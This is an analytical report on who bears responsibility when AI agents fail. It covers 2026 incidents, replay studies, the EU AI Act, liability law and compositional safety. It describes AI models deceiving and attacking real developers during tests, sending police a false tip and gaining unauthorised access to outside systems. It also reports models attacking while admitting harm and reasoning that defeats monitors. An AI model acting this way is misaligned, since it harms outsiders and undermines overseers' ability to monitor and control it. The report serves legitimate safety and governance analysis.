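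In a July case that needed no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the detectives' time. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

| Level | UK test | Philadelphia tip |
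|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people to finish its task | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police false information |
| Environment | Agents could post on public sites as well as download from them | The agent could submit a form on a live public site |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring raised an alarm on the fourth day, but nothing watched the test itself | Anthropic did not notice at the time |
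| Organisation | AISI had not reconsidered a policy on internet access that suited weaker models | The police waited about two months for a report |
| Safeguard sufficient on its own | Access that permits downloads but no posting | A block on submitting forms to outside sites |

A list of approved sites might not have been enough in the UK test, because programmers both download tools from GitHub, which hosted the project, and submit code to it. The control has to distinguish reading from writing. The purchasing company would need the same distinction if its search agent could fill in contact forms on suppliers' websites.

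AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. It is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Meta and Google had similar cases during the summer. Meta's occurred during an outside firm's test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and Google's model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

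### Two readings of the same events

In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, drew a similar lesson for the security firm Sophos. He had seen OpenAI's case mainly as a matter of containment, and he thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's. Taken to its conclusion, this reading implies that any capable agent would have done the same.

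By September, Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

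Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the stronger hints and 88% with them. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way, which suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole cause.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault: it recognised that the company was real but often acted against it anyway. Further evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference. A notice on the company's system saying that access was forbidden cut the rate of action against the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. A direct message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

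Mythos 5's behaviour was partly due to a decision about its training. Anthropic had trained one version on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it, which the company now considers a mistake.

### The replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested the two readings on the UK incident. Their test made use of the summaries that the harness periodically substitutes for the record of past work when a long task outgrows a model's context. Mythos 5's summary had described real people as "personas", so an error in the model's reasoning had passed through the harness and come back to the model as input.

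The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They reworded the summary neutrally, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications and ran 25 continuations for each, or 225 per model. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing the attack would harm a real person.

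With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm, but it kept attacking in every continuation, even with all 16 clarifications. With no stops in 25 runs, the true stopping rate could still be as high as about 12%, but there is no evidence in these runs that telling the model its target was a real person lowered the attack rate.

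A direct prohibition was much more effective, though not fully reliable. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 continuations.

The model's arguments also suggest that it was biased, not just confused. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some would probably have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

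Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

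Anthropic's replays of the PyPI case seem to contradict the UK result, because a single line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package as planned. The line explicitly stated that the system the model was contacting was on the public internet. In 22% of these replays, the model looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic placed its line in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to the plan, whereas the UK clarifications were in a summary of work already well under way.

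Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore have little influence by the time the model needs to follow it.

### Would any capable agent have done it?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour went beyond one transcript. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

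| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
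| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

These results count against the idea that any capable agent would have attacked. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5, but it attempted delivery in only one of 300 runs. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical, and a more skilled model would meet fewer obstacles. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of context.

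The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much comes from better recognition of tests.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports the opposite trend in OpenAI's models, based on tests AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release. Another reason GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret is that in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real ones. But Mythos 5 also stated that its targets were simulated when they were real, so a model's statement that its environment is simulated is a poor excuse for an attack.

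Anthropic ran its own simulations and got much higher rates for the newer models. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. In both sets of simulations, Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than its successors. But the successors' rates differ so much between the two sets that neither can serve as a forecast for deployment.

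The evidence fits a failure of both containment and the model. Mythos 5's reasoning would have harmed nobody if the connection had been closed, and even with it open, a model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real target would have done much less damage. An organisation can address containment with more confidence, because it can test whether a connection is closed, while nobody can yet show that a model will always stop. AISI (2026) accordingly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

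The purchasing company cannot cut its agents off from suppliers, so the UK test is the closer comparison. The company will depend more on monitoring, which biased reasoning can also defeat. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's case, the monitor caught the attack largely because the model wrote that it had done harm. The company should therefore run two checks on each payment, one that includes the agent's reasoning and one that uses only the order, the invoice and the bank's record.

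## Who is responsible for which part

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows how two organisations can both miss a duty. A commercial system usually involves more than two organisations, so they need to agree in advance who does what. They can sensibly start with who controls each part of the system, because an organisation can carry out a duty only if it can change the part concerned.

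### Who can change what

The model developer can retrain the model, adjust its filters or withdraw a version. The software firm that built the purchasing system's agents chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and maintains the harness. The purchasing company decides what the agents may access, how much they may spend, who approves what, and whether the system runs at all. The cloud company controls the machines and the network around them. Suppliers of outside tools can change those tools on their own servers without asking anyone.

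Often one party sees a fault and another has to fix it. The purchasing company sees its invoices but relies on the model developer, which never sees them, to retrain the model. Where one party has a duty to act, the others therefore need a duty to inform it. The model developer should announce a new version before it replaces the old one, and the company should report a wrong payment to the software firm even if it recovered the money.

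The division of responsibility also depends on how the company gets its system. If it builds its own agents, it is both agent developer and deployer. If it buys a finished agent from a model developer, one supplier controls the model, the harness and often the hosting. If its software firm downloads an open-weight model, nobody can replace that version without the firm's knowledge, but the firm can't rely on anyone else to repair it. A contract that assigns duties part by part will suit these different arrangements better than one that only labels a firm "the developer".

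### The division of duties in the Singapore report

A companion to the July 2026 report by Casper and Mindermann divides the work of managing the risks of agents under ten principles. The table summarizes six of them.

| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer | Platform provider | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits permissions to the current task and checks tool access before use | Decides which actions need fresh authorisation | Supplies isolated environments with restricted files and network | Whoever controls the product enforces isolation |
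| Traceable identity | Builds the system that issues credentials and proves who authorised an agent | Manages credentials and renews them when the agent or model changes | Ties credentials to one trusted environment | Decide what happens when an agent outlives its user's session |
| Adversarial resilience | Attacks the whole agent in tests, repeatedly | Tests its own tool connections and supply chain | Offers tools such as automated vulnerability scanning | Exchange information about threats |
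| Multi-agent stability | Sets rules for delegation and studies how errors could spread | Tests how the agents behave together | None listed | Design controls for the whole system |
| Runtime assurance (the running agent still behaves as approved) | Protects memory and makes rollback possible | Separates sessions and sets thresholds for intervention | Clears each session's data when it ends | Monitor the agent without relying on its own reports |
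| Interruptibility | Builds stop controls outside the agent's reasoning | Decides when to use them | None listed | Whoever controls the execution environment reverses the agent's effects |

Agent developers and deployers have duties under all ten principles, platform providers under four and model developers under two. Model developers must test their models against attack before release, provide verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and give notice of material changes to it. They have few duties partly because the companion excludes risks that agents inherit from their models, unless acting as an agent makes those risks worse. That boundary is hard to draw in cases like Mythos 5, whose recklessness came from its training but harmed outsiders only because the model could act.

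Shared duties are the most likely to go undone. For instance, the developer, the platform or a separate operator may provide independent monitoring, so each could reasonably assume that another is doing it. The purchasing company's contracts should name which one is responsible. Reversing an agent's effects may fall to the deployer, the platform provider or both. The purchasing company has to reverse a payment still in its one-day delay, because the bank takes instructions from its customer.

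Casper and Mindermann acknowledge several omissions. The controls cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not an agent that works exactly as designed and effectively pursues the wrong goal. They also do not rule out harm that spreads through society to people who have nothing to do with the agent.

The companion also leaves the retirement of agents to future work, but lists the steps: exporting or deleting data, revoking credentials, ending subagents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving audit evidence. If the purchasing company cancelled its subscription, a forgotten scheduled task might still have access to the company's bank account. The purchasing company should revoke that access itself before the software firm shuts down the agents, and export the logs before the cloud company deletes them.

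### Singapore's framework and the accountable human

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. On 20 May it added case studies and advice on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and people's tendency to trust automated output, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Neither the framework nor the companion report is law. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, so it starts with the deployer, whereas the companion report starts with technical controls and sets out what each supplier should contribute.

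According to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, the framework's central position is that humans are ultimately accountable. Under the framework, organisations should extend identity management to agents so that they can establish who is accountable for each one. They should also require human approval at important checkpoints, based on four triggers: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

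This position rules out blaming the agent, but it leaves open which human is accountable. The easiest person to blame is whoever clicked "approve", even if that person had too many requests to check properly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Casper and Mindermann report that Perplexity and Anthropic both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt their agents more often, which suggests that people can supervise an agent without approving each step.

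It would be fairer to hold people accountable for the decisions they have time to think about. In the purchasing company, the head of finance could answer for the account list and the spending caps, and a buyer could answer for the few orders the system refers to them. Both also need a way to stop the system. In a case study on OpenClaw, the Singapore authority recommends running kill switches separately from the agent so that it cannot tamper with them.

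### What the EU's AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider of a general-purpose model is a model developer, and a provider of an AI system is usually an agent developer. Neither term refers to the platform provider that hosts the agents. The Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

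In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates. The table lists the duties that matter most for agents.

| Role | Main duties | In application |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform the firms that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Since August 2025 |
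| Provider of a model with systemic risk (the most powerful models) | Also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, enable logging and human oversight, show accuracy and security | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
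| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Same dates |

Buying air filters isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so most of the Act's detailed requirements would not apply to the purchasing system even in 2028. But the requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI matters if the search agent writes to suppliers' sales staff. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the EU did not postpone this rule. The software firm and the purchasing company must also take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

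A high-risk system that is already on the market when the new requirements start to apply to its category is exempt as long as its design stays the same. This exemption is more useful for a medical scanner than for an agent, because an agent's developer may change its model and tools several times a year. A deployer would be unwise to assume that these changes are too small to end the exemption.

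The European Commission's AI Office supervises the model developer, and national authorities supervise the software firm and the purchasing company. If the company bought its agents from the model developer instead, the AI Office would also supervise the developer as the seller of the agents, but a national authority would still supervise the company. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the office has up to four months to reply whether it will. An agent can make many payments in that time, so the purchasing company needs its own way to stop the agent.

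### When a company becomes the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without writing any code. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. If the purchasing company commissioned a custom system and ran it under its own brand, it would be the provider.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 adds three ways in which a deployer or other party can become the provider:

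- It puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

It is easy to change an agent's purpose by mistake, because a new request may be enough. Newswav's *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* describes a test in which a user asked Claude to identify employees likely to leave, based on their performance and leave requests. Claude ranked them on the user's third try. Assessing employees is a high-risk use under the Act. One such request to the purchasing system might not count as changing its purpose, but using it to rank the workshop's staff every month probably would.

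The study, by the organisation Aithos, also shows how little a deployer can rely on the model to refuse. The most compliant model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed the law in 54% of scenarios, and the least compliant, from Moonshot AI, did so in 7%. Newer models may do better, but the purchasing company can withhold personnel files from the agents, which works whatever the model does.

Once a new provider takes over, the original one must still cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. Software firms therefore have a good reason to prohibit high-risk use in their contracts. Article 25's rules on becoming the provider of a high-risk system don't yet apply, because that part of the Act has been postponed.

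Under a separate test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes that model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of that. A firm could therefore make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under this test, though it might still be the provider of a system built on it.

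### The research exemption

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The 2026 incidents fit neither description well, because the tests were meant to be simulations but had real victims. MLex (2026) reports that the Commission will assess each incident separately and that it thinks a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objects that this gives companies too little legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its test environment.

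A developer has to test a dangerous model to learn what rules it needs, and might test less if every experiment brought the full duties of a product launch. But an outsider suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. Applying the exemption only while a test stays contained would protect research and still give the developer a strong reason to check the connection.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission has asked more than 30 AI companies for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Constantin's account draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

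On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so there is no finding against either company.

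Sources disagree about what the Commission could do next. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted by MLex, says that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's access to the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* lists market restrictions among the powers that took effect on 2 August. The wording of Article 93 explains much of the disagreement. The Commission may *request* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company willing to pay the fine might keep selling for a while, though few would want to try.

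### Who can claim compensation

AI Act fines go to public budgets, so a victim seeking compensation must rely on contracts and liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes compensation easier to get for some victims, because it treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims should check the national law, because courts in a state that misses the deadline may still apply older rules.

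Three features of the directive matter for agents:

- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A model developer could therefore be liable for a defective model inside someone else's agent.
- A manufacturer that still controls the software, for instance through updates, can be liable for defects that appear after the sale.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

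Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as property and data used only for work. A mechanic injured because defective purchasing software ordered the wrong part might have a claim, but the purchasing company could not use the directive to recover a payment to a fraudster. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on fault-based AI liability in 2025, so contracts and national law still govern such losses.

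Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law thus turns Singapore's principle of human accountability into a rule that courts apply, but it does not specify how several companies should divide the damages.

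### The payments agent pays a fraudster

Suppose a criminal sets up a shell company and e-mails an offer of air filters at a third below the usual price, payable in advance. The search agent reports the offer, the orchestrator adds the shell company to the supplier list, and the payments agent sends €9,000 for filters that never arrive. The orchestrator can add suppliers because the purchasing company switched on that option to save its finance department work. The company also ignored advice to set a spending cap.

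The criminal owes the whole sum but has disappeared. Of the remaining parties, the purchasing company could have prevented the loss most easily, by leaving the option off. The software firm could have made finance confirm every new supplier. The cloud company had no reason to notice anything. The model developer could have trained the model to treat more e-mails as suspicious, but this e-mail contained no hidden instructions, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

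The purchasing company bears the loss first. A payment made with its credentials by a system it authorised usually counts as authorised, so the bank has no automatic duty to refund it. Banks in the euro area must now compare the recipient's name with the account holder's before a transfer, but here the names match because the shell company owns the account. The check would be more useful against a criminal who put their own account number on a genuine supplier's invoice, so the payment tool should refuse the payment when the names don't match, rather than pass the mismatch to the agent as a warning.

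The company could then claim against the software firm, but the firm would point out that it had supplied a safe setting and advised a cap. Even a successful claim might not recover everything, because software contracts often limit liability to a year's fees. At €400 a month, that would be €4,800, leaving the company €4,200 short. The company has no contract with the model developer, and without one, many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss.

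Changing one fact can change who should be held responsible first. The table assumes ordinary contracts, and specific terms or national laws could also change the answer.

| What happened instead | Who should answer first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The option was on by default and the manual did not mention it | Software firm | The company had no reason to look for it |
| A bug made the payment tool skip finance's list | Software firm | The tool failed to do the check that the firm had promised |
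| The cloud company's permission service failed, and the harness treated the silence as approval | Software firm, which may then claim from the cloud company | The harness should have stopped the task |
| The model developer substituted a weaker model without the notice it had promised | Software firm to its customer, and the model developer to the software firm | The software firm lost its chance to repeat the tests |
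| A buyer saw the bank's warning of a mismatch and approved the payment anyway | Purchasing company | It had both the information and the means to stop |

Most of these disputes would depend on who knew what and when. The buyer should therefore keep its own copy of the settings, versions and logs, since otherwise the main evidence might be on the servers of the company it is claiming against.

### Gaps between the parties

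*Agents of different firms.* Suppose a supplier's sales agent replaces an out-of-stock filter with one it describes as compatible, and the purchasing company's orchestrator accepts. The filter doesn't fit. Both agents stayed within their spending limits, and neither firm's staff saw the exchange. A company is generally bound by the orders its automated systems place, so the purchasing company may have to pay and then dispute the supplier's description.

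Casper and Mindermann make whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent, but here each company operates its own layer. They also note that commercial sensitivity can prevent companies from testing their agents together. Before their agents trade, the two companies could agree to put catalogue numbers in every order, keep matching records, allow a day for cancellation and decide who pays for a misdescription. The purchasing company has no such agreement with an unknown supplier, so it should let its agents place only cancellable orders with that supplier's agent.

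*Open-weight models.* If the software firm uses an open-weight model, the licence will probably disclaim all warranties, and the model's creator may not know that the firm uses it. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to inform the firms that build on them, unless the models pose systemic risk. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the product. The software firm therefore takes over much of the model developer's role, and should do the attack testing and write the assumptions of use itself. The purchasing company should ask to see the test results and the assumptions before it accepts a lower price.

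*People with no contract.* Suppose the search agent sends one supplier's confidential quote to a rival. The supplier never agreed to deal with an agent, can't inspect its logs and had no chance to negotiate a liability limit. It may have a claim under trade-secret or negligence law, but it would first have to discover the leak and prove where it came from. Private individuals are somewhat better protected because EU data-protection law lets them claim compensation for unlawful handling of their personal data. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

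Compulsory insurance could help, as it does with cars, because the insurer pays the victim and then settles with the other companies. But motor insurers set their prices from decades of accident records. Casper and Mindermann say the methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility are still at an early stage. A requirement to report incidents would help build the records that insurers need.

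### More duty for developers or for deployers?

One argument for placing more duty on model developers is that an improvement to a model protects every system built on it, and only the developer can make that improvement. Developers also make choices that nobody downstream can see, and the people affected may have no influence over them. For example, the people whose systems Mythos 5 attacked had no say in which version Anthropic released. Regulators can also supervise developers more closely than deployers, because there are far fewer developers.

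The objection to making developers liable for every bad payment is that they don't know what their customers will connect a model to. Developers would have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, or forbid agents from making payments. Deployers would also have less reason to set limits.

The case for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the task, grant access and benefit from the work. They can also impose limits that hold whatever the model does, and switch the system off. But many lack the knowledge to do this well. A company with no software engineers, for example, could hardly repeat the *HarnessRisk* comparison to find out which harness is safest for its model.

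The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. To see how this might apply to agents, suppose 1,000 companies use the same model and each loses €2,000 a year to fraudulent payments, or €2 million in total. Better model training would cost the developer €1.2 million a year and prevent 90% of the losses, saving €1.8 million. Spending caps and account lists would cost the companies €300 each, or €300,000 in total, and prevent 80%, saving €1.6 million. Either measure is worthwhile alone, but the companies' measures give the larger net benefit. They would also leave only €400,000 of losses, so the training would then cost more than it could save.

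The result changes when the harm falls on outsiders. A spending cap doesn't protect a stranger whose computer an agent breaks into, and a deployer that doesn't bear the loss has less reason to prevent it. Better training may then be the cheapest or only protection.

This favours dividing responsibility by type of harm. Deployers should be mostly responsible for losses that they can limit through the permissions and caps they set, if their suppliers have told them which limits the system needs. Model developers should bear more responsibility for dangerous behaviour that a deployer cannot detect or contain, especially behaviour that endangers outsiders. Agent developers should be responsible for the default settings, because a small company will probably leave most of them unchanged.

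## Why safe parts can make an unsafe system, and how guarantees are combined

The purchasing system could be unsafe even if every organisation behind it did its duty. The software firm might test each agent separately and find nothing wrong, because testing one part alone can't show what it makes possible in combination with another.

### The smallest example

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which only *f* is forbidden. One rule connects them: a system that has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ also has *f*. To find everything a system can do, start with the capabilities it has, apply every rule whose conditions they meet, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure, written cl. A system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here the closures are:

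- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe because it doesn't meet the rule's condition. Together, the two agents meet it, so the combined system can do *f*.

The result depends on the rule having two conditions. If every rule had only one, every capability of the combined system would already belong to at least one of its parts, and checking each part separately would be enough.

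As Spera acknowledges, the underlying fact follows from logic that dates from the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into harmful ones. The paper's contribution is to apply the fact to agents and provide a procedure for checking a given set of them.

In the purchasing system, *u*₁ could be the orchestrator's permission to add suppliers to the payment list, *u*₂ the payments agent's ability to pay anyone on the list, and *f* a payment to an account that finance never confirmed. Auditors who examined the two agents separately would correctly find that the orchestrator can't move money and that the payments agent pays only listed accounts.

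Larger systems can require several rounds of applying the rules. Suppose the company lets the orchestrator add suppliers and forbids only payments to fraudsters. If the system reads strangers' e-mails and can add suppliers, a fraudster can persuade it to add them to the list. If a fraudster is on the list and the system can pay listed suppliers, the fraudster can get paid. The table shows the closure for each combination.

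| Starting capabilities | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Can a fraudster get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read e-mails, add suppliers | Fraudster on the list | Nothing | No |
| Read e-mails, pay suppliers | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Add suppliers, pay suppliers | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| All three | Fraudster on the list | Fraudster paid | Yes |

Testing every pair of agents would miss this problem. In the table, removing any one of the three capabilities makes the system safe. The company needs to read e-mails and pay suppliers, so it should remove the permission to add suppliers.

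The calculation is fast, so the software firm could repeat it whenever it adds a tool. Compiling the complete list of capabilities and rules it needs is much harder. If the list omits a rule, the closure may be too small and an unsafe system may look safe. In the UK institute's test, agents left messages for each other on a public website. An auditor who had listed only the official message channels would have missed the rule that agents can also communicate this way. A complete list is realistic for a payments agent with two tools, but much less so for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

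The closure also treats each capability as either present or absent, so it shows that a fraudster could get paid, but not how likely that is or how much the company would lose.

### How common such interactions are

Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks to find out how often agents' tasks involve rules with several conditions. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier results together, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. Most of these joint dependencies may be harmless, so 42.6% is not a failure rate, but it suggests that the kind of rule that defeats separate checks is common in ordinary work.

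An automatic procedure identified the dependencies in the larger benchmark, and people checked a tenth of them. Spera has a provisional patent on the method and plans to repeat the count on two more benchmarks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured actual failures in harnesses that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools as they gain experience. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to the group allowed to use the bank accounts on file, and another adds a new account to the file. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account, which nobody intended.

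The researchers ran each task with the original harness, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and the updates did not stop it from doing its job. There were no attackers. They then tested groups of three updates the same way, counting a failure only if every smaller combination was safe.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe groups of three |
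|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The large difference between 14.0% and 1.5% probably reflects how often each benchmark's tasks involve two updates at once, and eleven pairs are too few to give a useful rate. All the tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, so the rates may not hold for better models. But a better model would not necessarily help in Bob's case, because an agent that applied the access rule perfectly would still let him in.

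Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If a harness holds *n* notes, *n* instructions and *n* tools, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ ways to combine items of at least two kinds, which is 1,300 for ten of each and 9,200 for twenty. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a map of known and likely interactions, and check an action only when it brings together all the items in one of them. In the banking tasks, this cut the unsafe pairs from 22 to 2 while checking about a third of the actions. It added 32.5 seconds per task, compared with 103.9 for checking every action. Some unsafe interactions may still go unchecked, because an AI model helps identify the likely ones and can miss some.

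### Contracts between the parts

Engineers can also avoid testing every combination by giving each part an assume-guarantee contract, the kind of conditional guarantee suggested earlier for the base model. Two parts fit together when one part's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption.

The payment tool, for example, can guarantee that money goes only to confirmed accounts as long as no one outside finance can change the supplier list. The software firm could check that assumption by reading the orchestrator's permissions, without running either agent, but only if someone had written the assumption down.

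Contracts can also fail when they rely on each other in a circle. Suppose the orchestrator guarantees correct payments if the payments agent compares invoices with orders, and the payments agent guarantees correct payments if the orchestrator has already compared them. Both contracts could be true even if neither makes the comparison. One way to prevent this is to order the parts so that each relies only on guarantees already established by earlier parts.

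Bensalem and colleagues propose such an order. Its three layers follow the stages at which information becomes available. The table shows how the layers apply to the purchasing system.

| Layer | Question | New information at this stage | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is this plan what the user asked for, and do the rules allow it? | The request, the user's role and the company's policies | The plan is to order forty filters for at most €500 |
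| Operating conditions | Is the system in a situation it was approved for? | The current state of its surroundings | The supplier has been on finance's list for 30 days and the permission service is working |
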